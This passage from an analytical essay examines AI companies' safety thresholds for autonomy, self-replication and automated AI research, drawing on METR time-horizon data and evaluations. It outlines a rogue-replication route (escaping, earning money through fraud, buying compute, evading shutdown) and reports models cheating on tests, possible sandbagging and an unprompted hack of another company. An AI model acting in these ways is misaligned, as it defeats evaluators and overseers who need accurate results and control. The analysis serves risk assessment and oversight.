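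Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a false alarm could have halted training. Repeated false alarms could also teach staff to ignore the tests. Anthropic removed most of this downside in 2024 by turning the trigger into a checkpoint. OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work on preparedness.

Defenders of low triggers can answer that the triggers are meant to go off early. Anthropic planned a sixfold buffer, so a model that triggered its tests would by design be fairly harmless. Early triggers also show how models are developing. Mowshowitz accepted that every decent model was at least Medium by 2025 and that everyone agreed OpenAI could release such models, but he was sorry to lose the scale. He had used it to estimate that GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored about 1.8 for autonomy, where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical.

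Whether a trigger is too low therefore depends on what it triggers. Better protection for a model's weights is worth having even if the alarm is false, and Mowshowitz thought that companies should already have had most of the security measures OpenAI planned for its High level. A pause in training is much harder to justify for a model that can do an afternoon's programming. Anthropic made a mistake in 2023 by tying a possible pause to such an early sign, and making that sign a checkpoint instead was a sensible correction.

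### Wrong variable: whether replication is dangerous in itself

A third group of critics doubts that replication was the right thing to measure. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) concerns how AI agents that nobody controls might build up a large population that is hard to shut down. The route is easiest to follow in five steps:

1. **Getting out.** A copy of the model starts running on computers that its developer does not control. Thieves may have stolen the weights, the developer may have released them, or the model may have copied itself out.
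2. **Earning money.** The copy pays its way through online work or crime, such as fraud.
3. **Growing.** It spends the money on more computing power and runs further copies, which earn money in turn.
4. **Surviving.** The copies evade the cloud companies and police forces that try to shut them down.
5. **Doing harm.** The population becomes large enough to do serious damage, for instance through cyberattacks.

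Copying is only a small part of this. Suppose each copy costs $500 a day to run, earns $600, and spends it all on computing power. Then 100 copies can pay for 120 the next day, and the population doubles in about four days. If each copy earns only $450, the population shrinks by 10% a day. It also shrinks if each copy earns $600 but the authorities shut down a fifth of the copies every day, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model could pass every test of renting a server and copying its weights and still die out. Whether it spread would depend on how much it could earn and how hard people tried to stop it, and both can change while the model stays the same.

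People debating this online disagree about how easy it would be to stop. One thought that crime would be hard to prevent but that cutting off purchases of computing power would be fairly easy. Another replied that this would mean controlling who can buy or rent ordinary servers with eight high-end chips, which could be very difficult. An agent might also have no weights of its own and run on other companies' models, moving to a new provider whenever one cut it off. At first only a few companies would offer models good enough for long tasks, so they could intervene, but this would become harder as openly released models improved.

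OpenAI (2023) had treated replication as dangerous in itself, arguing that a model able to survive on its own might adapt to attempts to shut it down. It also took replication as a sign of general ability, since such a model could probably make coherent plans across many kinds of work. OpenAI's narrower 2025 definition left out any harm that relied on a capability OpenAI tracked elsewhere.

Mowshowitz strongly disliked this change. He thought a policy of defending only against attacks someone can describe in detail was "doomed", especially for replication. His argument has some merit, since a capable model might find a route that nobody had predicted. But a threshold must specify which ability to test and how much of it is too much, and a developer can't work out either from his argument.

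The best argument for keeping a replication threshold is that replication makes other harms harder to reverse. If a developer finds that criminals are using its model for attacks, it can add filters or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either to copies running on someone else's computers. Replication is most dangerous in combination with another harmful ability, so a model that could persist on its own should perhaps face a lower threshold for hacking than one that could not. OpenAI's 2025 definition makes such a combination easy to miss. A model that was moderately good at hacking, fraud and avoiding shutdown might fall below the High level for cybersecurity and reach no other tracked threshold, even if the three abilities together were dangerous.

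A replication threshold also misses agents that stay inside the company that built them. Some participants in the online debate pointed out that a model too weak to survive outside could still do serious damage inside the company, where it might have wide access and few controls. The risk from such a model depends more on its permissions than on whether it can pay for a server.

### Bundled: three dangers joined by "or"

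A model could reach OpenAI's 2023 Critical level for model autonomy by meeting any one of three conditions. These conditions require different abilities and call for different safeguards. The table's second and third columns are an interpretation.

| Condition in 2023 | What the model must be able to do | What would reduce the danger | Where OpenAI put it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive and replicate in the wild | Earn money, obtain computing power, avoid shutdown | Secure weights; checks on customers by cloud and payment companies | Research Category, with no threshold |
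| Self-exfiltrate under current security | Find and exploit flaws in OpenAI's own defences | Isolation, monitoring and stronger security | No threshold of its own; largely covered by cybersecurity |
| Conduct AI research fully autonomously | Choose, run and check experiments | Limits on internal use; human review of research | Self-improvement, with a higher Critical level |

A model could meet one condition and be far from meeting the others. An excellent automated researcher might be unable to escape from a well-defended company, while a much weaker model that was good at fraud might support itself outside. An outsider could not have told from a "Critical" rating which condition the model had met. In every case, the response would have been to stop further development until the risk came down to High. Stopping development does nothing about copies that have already escaped, and better security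 can prevent an escape but does not slow down automated research.

The "or" also made the Critical level harder to rule out. OpenAI could declare a model Critical by showing that it met one condition, but to rule the level out it had to show that the model met none of the three. If the company were 90% sure that the model failed each condition, and the three were independent, it would be only about 73% sure that the model failed them all (0.9³). The conditions are related in practice, so the loss of confidence would be smaller, but a developer could be no surer of ruling out the whole level than of ruling out its least certain condition.

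There was a reasonable argument for bundling three conditions into one threshold, given that OpenAI wanted only a few thresholds. A bundled threshold is crossed as soon as any one of its conditions is met. If a company has no safeguards tailored to any of the three dangers, stopping development is a sensible first response to all of them. The bundle made more sense as a signal to stop development than as a guide to which safeguards to build.

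The 2025 split fixed much of this. Self-improvement got its own tests and levels, and escape was treated mainly as a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI warned that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring and sandboxes (the isolated environments in which it runs models) could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. A High cybersecurity rating therefore calls for safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. These safeguards suit an attempted escape much better than a general halt would.

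The split left replication with no threshold. The only response OpenAI lists for it is to convert it to a Tracked Category, and the framework does not specify what test result or event would prompt this. The research condition also became harder to meet. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency on its own, but the 2025 level requires a superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed-up. Mowshowitz thought all three old conditions were well below the new level and already "five alarm fires". OpenAI could have separated the three dangers without raising the level for any of them.

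OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* again joins several abilities, this time with "and". Its top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and hides its actions so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect them. One example is a model that acquires resources while people are trying to stop it. A model reaches this tier only when it has all the listed abilities, whereas any one of them would be enough if they were joined by "or". On a literal reading, a model with superhuman research ability that did not try to hide its actions would fall short of the tier. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

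Two events in 2026 made the split harder to justify. In July, OpenAI models hacked another company without human direction, and Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that some experts thought the models might have crossed one of OpenAI's own red lines. In September, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model that can break into many well-protected systems has much of what it needs to escape, so under the 2023 framework OpenAI would also have had to decide whether Astra was Critical for autonomy. The 2025 framework did not require that decision, and it had no threshold for whether such a model could keep copies of itself running after an escape.

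## The view that the thresholds had not been reached

The simplest explanation for why developers declared no upper threshold crossed is that no model had crossed one. On this view the frameworks worked as intended, since developers had set the thresholds at abilities that models did not yet have. Recent evidence supports this explanation. Models have failed at open-ended research even when researchers gave them generous resources, and METR has agreed with developers that particular models fell short of the thresholds, sometimes while criticising the developers' own evidence.

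### What a tripwire should do

Karnofsky set out the logic in 2024, in papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He called promises like those in the safety frameworks "if-then commitments", and the capabilities that trigger them "tripwires". *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six tripwires. Five concerned weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion. The sixth was a model that could do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at a similar cost, or that by any means made AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in the company.

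A tripwire is useful only if a developer sets it before models have the capability, so it is normal for a long time to pass before any model reaches it. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky judged that even the best models at the time probably could not significantly increase the number of people able to deploy catastrophic weapons. He still wanted companies to plan for models that could.

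By the same logic, models should saturate the easy tests first. A model that does badly on those is far from the tripwire under almost any interpretation, so vague wording matters only once models do well. For that stage, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could in principle run within a year or so. A limit eval for weapons might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, nobody would have a practical way to show that it lacked the capability, and the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had it.

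When models saturate tests of short programming tasks, that alone does not show that the research thresholds have failed. But anyone who believes models remain below those thresholds needs a harder test that models still fail.

### Agents given a researcher's question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a limit eval for research. An AI agent worked on the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without seeing the papers. Neither paper was public, so the agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. Each paper's lead author then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

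One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, without reacting to harmless changes. For each question the agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose framework called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

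The agents were able to do the engineering. They repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

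The reviewers rejected both papers. David Africa gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen gave the paper on the detector 1 out of 6, objecting that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The only result Nguyen considered respectable was an alternative detector the agent had built, which beat two existing methods on artificial data. But its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

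The agents' logs help explain the failures. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data, and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. A copy of the model acting as a reviewer rejected every draft and made many of the objections the experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

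Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, in case OpenClaw had held the agents back. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending it all in just over two days, but its experiments were also too small and produced nothing new. Its one improvement on the earlier agent was that it found and used a real dataset.

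These failures concern judging whether an idea deserves more time and knowing when to start again, the parts of a researcher's job that short tasks leave out. They are good evidence that the tested models could not "conduct AI research fully autonomously", as OpenAI's 2023 Critical level required, or take over all of AI research, as in Google DeepMind's second research level.

The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold. A new researcher has a supervisor, and few could write a conference paper alone in six days. The original authors had spent months on theirs and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues replied that more time would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults, since neither Claude agent used all the time it had. That is plausible, but they tested no people under the same conditions. But the agents also forgot written instructions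 and lost track of the deadline, which an employer would mind in a junior researcher too.

The experiment does very little to settle whether thresholds based on acceleration had been reached, because research can speed up greatly while people still choose its direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI progress might not depend on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

The sample is also small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclosed as a possible bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. A stronger model, or software built more carefully around it, might do better.

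### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. METR did not rely on its own main measurement, the model's time horizon, because the model had cheated on many tasks. The estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures robust.

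This is an argument from continuity. If the best existing models are well below a threshold and a new model is only slightly better, the new model is probably below it too. The argument becomes less reliable each time METR uses it, because a series of small improvements can add up to a large one. It also depends on figures from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

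METR's conclusion concerned the Critical level and full automation. It did not address whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's lower High level.

After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR concluded that even further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through research automation or uncontrolled replication. That November, it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. By June 2026, METR could draw a conclusion only about the model it had tested.

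### Far below, near, or unknown

"Not reached" can describe three different situations. A model is far below a threshold if it fails easy tests of the skills the threshold requires. It is near but below if it passes those tests and fails a harder one that resembles the real capability. If it passes every available test, or its results are unreliable, nobody can tell whether it has reached the threshold. A developer can carry on in the first situation and should be preparing safeguards in the second. In the third, Anthropic's 2024 rule required the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

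Anthropic's claims that its models were below the thresholds became weaker over time. In October 2024 it described its models as sufficiently far from the thresholds. By February 2026 it claimed only that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" being able to automate research fully.

Google DeepMind appears to be the furthest from its thresholds. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, in October 2026 it remained "significantly short" of its alert thresholds for machine learning research, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. That would put its models far below the critical level, although this is FutureSearch's summary and not the company's own determination.

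It is harder to tell which level OpenAI's models had reached. Its statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" puts them below the Critical level but doesn't indicate how far below. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that this met a stricter definition, which requires autonomy. An intern is much less capable than the "superhuman research-scientist agent" in OpenAI's Critical definition, but it may be close to the assistant in the High definition.

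Experts looking at the same facts also disagree about how far models are from the thresholds. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, held a workshop in July 2025. Its report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, describes two readings of AI companies' growing use of AI in their research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Even a correct finding that models are far below the thresholds may soon be out of date. Karnofsky (2025) warned in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that many risks had not emerged yet but could emerge quickly.

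### Would the alarm have gone off?

A negative test result is stronger evidence that a model has not crossed a threshold when the test is more likely to detect a crossing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having crossed, and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects 90% of real crossings, a negative result lowers the chance to about 2% (0.02/0.82). If it detects only 30%, the chance falls to about 15% (0.14/0.94). If it detects none, the chance stays at 20%, because the result would be negative whether or not the model had crossed.

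The survey Anthropic used to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold for Opus 4.6 seems to have been fairly insensitive. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised its most important question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw no chance would have ticked the same box. Five of the 16 staff first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and afterwards counted none of the 16 as believing that the model met the threshold, though one had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But because Anthropic questioned only the staff who had given higher answers, the follow-up could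 only reduce the number counted as believing that the model met the threshold.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was below full automation. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. This gives the view the independent evidence it needs and makes it likely that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, even though Anthropic had not shown this. However, evidence from public use arrives only after release, too late to decide which safeguards the release required. It could also miss research automation inside an AI company.

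Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, could also keep an evaluation from showing that a threshold had been reached. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior.

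The most direct way to check a test is to run it on something that should trigger it. OpenAI's decision on Astra is a partial check of this kind, but it concerned cybersecurity and does not show that any company's tests would detect an automated researcher. Kirgis and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale. The AI reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so they could not tell whether it recognised quality or simply rejected everything. Giving it a good paper by human researchers would have helped them find out. A developer could check its research tests by having its own entry-level researchers take them. If those researchers pass and the model fails, the model probably lacks something the job requires. If they fail too, the test is harder than the job, and the model's failure is no evidence that it is below the threshold.

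## Task length as a guide to the thresholds

A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time, is relevant to every threshold that concerns research or long independent work. It is most relevant to Anthropic's 2023 replication trigger, which the company stated in hours of expert work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

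1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks under time. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times and either passes or fails. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
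3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. It can also be turned round to give the horizon at any other success rate, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

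A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The human comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR timed only the successes.

### The trend from 2023 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, and since 2024 it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.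 The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
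| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | | at least 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | | 11.3 h to over 270 h |

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but those for Opus 4.5 and earlier models do not.

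Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 came from crossing this range. Later growth is more impressive because difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes.

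### Where the measurement runs out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, with few such tasks left. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none is longer than 30 hours. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

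*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did well on RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks.

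Strangely, if METR counts all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR tried other reasonable curves and allowed for errors in the task lengths, most of the changes lowered the estimate. The lowest estimate it reported for a combination of these changes was about 5 hours 9 minutes.

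Cheating made it hard to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR endorsed neither figure. It presumably counted cheating as failure to get the low figure and as success to get the high one.

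METR has since changed its approach. In September 2026, it based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The ceiling therefore came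 from the 2026 task suite rather than the models.

### The trigger stated in hours

To set off Anthropic's 2023 trigger, a model had to succeed at least once in ten tries on at least half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks. This is a much lower bar than a 50% horizon of that length. If the tries are independent, a model with a chance *p* of success on each try passes the task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a model with a *p* of about 6.7% would have an even chance of passing each task. It would need to pass three of Anthropic's five placeholder tasks to set off the trigger, and its chance of doing so would also be one half.

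METR's curves give a rough idea of when models reached this level. The next table uses a four-hour task, the geometric midpoint of Anthropic's range, and assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which is about what Kwa and colleagues found. It compares two extremes, one in which the ten tries are independent and one in which a model that fails a task once will always fail it, so extra tries do not help.

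| Model | Success per try on a four-hour task | Tasks passed if tries are independent | Tasks passed if tries always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 93% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32% | 98% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | almost 100% | 56% |

Real attempts fall between the extremes. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the time horizon METR measured for it at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes sense if tasks of the same length need different skills. A model that doesn't know how to use a particular tool will probably fail all ten times, while one that only makes careless mistakes will eventually succeed.

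If GPT-5's tries had been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, it would have passed 99.9% of those tasks within ten tries. Based on METR's figures, it would have passed about two-thirds. The true share is probably a little higher, because METR made only six to eight attempts at each task. A model with a 7% chance per try would fail eight times in a row more than half the time, so GPT-5 might have passed some of the tasks it "always" failed if it had been given a few more tries.

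Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore have set off the 2023 trigger on either assumption. Its horizon would still be above four hours after a 20% cut, the largest that METR's correction made. Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have set off the trigger depends on how much extra tries help. This matters because Anthropic released the model in February 2025 and did not activate its ASL-3 protections until May. Under the 2023 policy, a positive result in February would have required a pause in training.

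METR's tasks differ from Anthropic's, which included building a worm that spreads across a poorly secured network. A model might be better or worse at that than at ordinary programming. METR's contractors may also have been slower than the experts Anthropic had in mind. But Anthropic planned to train the model on similar tasks before the test and to have a person read the transcripts for failures caused by poor elicitation, and both would have raised its score. A Claude model most likely crossed this threshold in 2025. By then Anthropic had replaced the trigger with the checkpoint.

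### The checkpoint that replaced it

The checkpoint was the ability to carry out "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. This wording kept the task length in hours but dropped the ten tries and the pass mark. It also gave no success rate, so when Claude models met the checkpoint depends on the rate one chooses.

At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4's horizon was 1 hour 41 minutes, which falls short of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely enters it, at 2 hours 2 minutes on the older suite. Opus 4.5, in November 2025, is the first Claude model clearly inside the range by METR's figures. The case for Opus 4.6 is stronger, because its horizon was above the top of the range and even METR's lowest adjusted estimate exceeds four hours. At an 80% success rate, none of these models qualifies. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, and its figures for Opus 4.6 imply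 about 70 minutes.

Both readings are defensible. A 50% success rate is plenty for a warning sign, and a model that finishes half of all four-hour tasks can certainly do "a wide range" of them. Someone who wanted to know whether the model could be left alone with such work would ask for a higher rate. The wording was flawed because it didn't set a success rate, and Anthropic could have fixed it by specifying one.

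In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised that when models reached the checkpoint, it would specify the safeguards for its research threshold in more detail and update its list of thresholds. By May 2025 it had written those safeguards, so in the policy that took effect on 14 May it promised only the security standard, the full research tests and an update on its progress. Anthropic still referred to the checkpoint in that policy as something in the future.

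Anthropic activated the ASL-3 security standard that same month, but it did so because of the risk from weapons. By February 2026 it was assessing Opus 4.6 against the entry-level researcher threshold itself. Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that threshold using the checkpoint, so it had to rely on evidence that was harder to interpret, such as its staff survey.

### Reliability over a week's work

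A 50% success rate is a poor guide to whether an employer could depend on a model. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about an eleventh as long. One commenter in an online discussion, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, guessed that 29 minutes was closer, but the difference matters little here.

Suppose the employer gives the model a 40-hour (2,400-minute) task, about a week's work. The two horizons determine the curve's steepness, β, because the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. With h at 289 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, β is about 0.585. The predicted chance of success on the 40-hour task is then 1 / (1 + (2,400/289)^0.585), or about 22%. On the same curve, the model would succeed 98% of the time on tasks that last 289 × (1/0.98 − 1)^(1/0.585) minutes,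 or about 22 seconds.

Neither number is very reliable. METR had no tasks as long as 40 hours. Measuring success rates near 100% would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve for Opus 4.5 was also too shallow, because METR had not yet removed the penalty on steep curves. A steeper curve would give a lower chance of success on the 40-hour task and a longer 98% horizon.

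The choice of formula matters even more. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as it would if every minute carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. METR tested alternatives including a Weibull curve, which allows that risk to fall as the task goes on, and found that it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve. The table applies each formula to Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes.

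| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | 98% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, through both of METR's estimates | 27 min | 22% | 22 seconds |
| Weibull, through both of METR's estimates | 27 min | 15% | 11 seconds |
| Logistic, with an 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon | 58 min | 14% | 3 min |
| Constant half-life | 93 min | 0.3% | 8 min |

The constant half-life curve fits Opus 4.5 badly, since it would put the 80% horizon at more than three times METR's estimate. The other three curves still give a range of 14% to 22% for the chance of finishing a week-long task, and 11 seconds to three minutes for the 98% horizon. All four imply that Opus 4.5 would have failed most week-long tasks and been almost completely reliable only on very short ones.

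A model with a 22% chance of finishing a project would probably, like GPT-5, finish some projects nearly every time and others never, rather than finish any given project on about its fifth attempt. A company could automate the projects the model reliably finishes if it knew in advance which they were. It would still need people for the others, whereas an entry-level researcher has to be able to do most of the work to keep the job.

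Extending the trend into the future is risky for similar reasons. Kwa and colleagues chose a month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and become productive at around that point. Their central estimate for when models would reach a 50% horizon of one month was mid-2029. Reaching it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would take 3.8 doublings. Models would get there in January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in June 2027 at 131 days, and in April 2028 at the original 207 days.

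The dates depend less on the starting point than on the pace of the trend. Using Opus 4.6's lower score on private tasks delays the first date by only about two months. Requiring 80% success delays it by about ten months, if the gap between the two horizons stays the same. Kwa and colleagues expected that automating AI research would speed up the trend and that slower growth in computing power would slow it. They also warned that their tasks might not represent real work, in which case a one-month horizon could arrive on schedule without making anyone's job redundant.

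### What a horizon leaves out of a job

A short horizon is good evidence that a model cannot do a researcher's job. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and was far from being able to do that job. A long horizon is much weaker evidence that a model can do the job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check.

Real work is messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the model was working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If that pattern continues, messiness will delay the automation of a job but not prevent it. However, the data ended in early 2025, and even the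 messiest tasks had to be tidy enough for the models' work to be scored.

Employees also know things that are not in the instructions. When METR timed people on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI agents performed as the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would equal 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes of work for someone who knew the project well. METR therefore compares its estimates to the work of a new hire or a freelancer. This makes time horizon a better guide to an entry-level researcher's first weeks than to a senior colleague's job, but even a junior researcher learns the project within a few months.

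Code can also pass every automatic test and still be too badly written or documented for anyone to use. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the artificial tasks, the automatic scoring and the small, unrepresentative sample of human testers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

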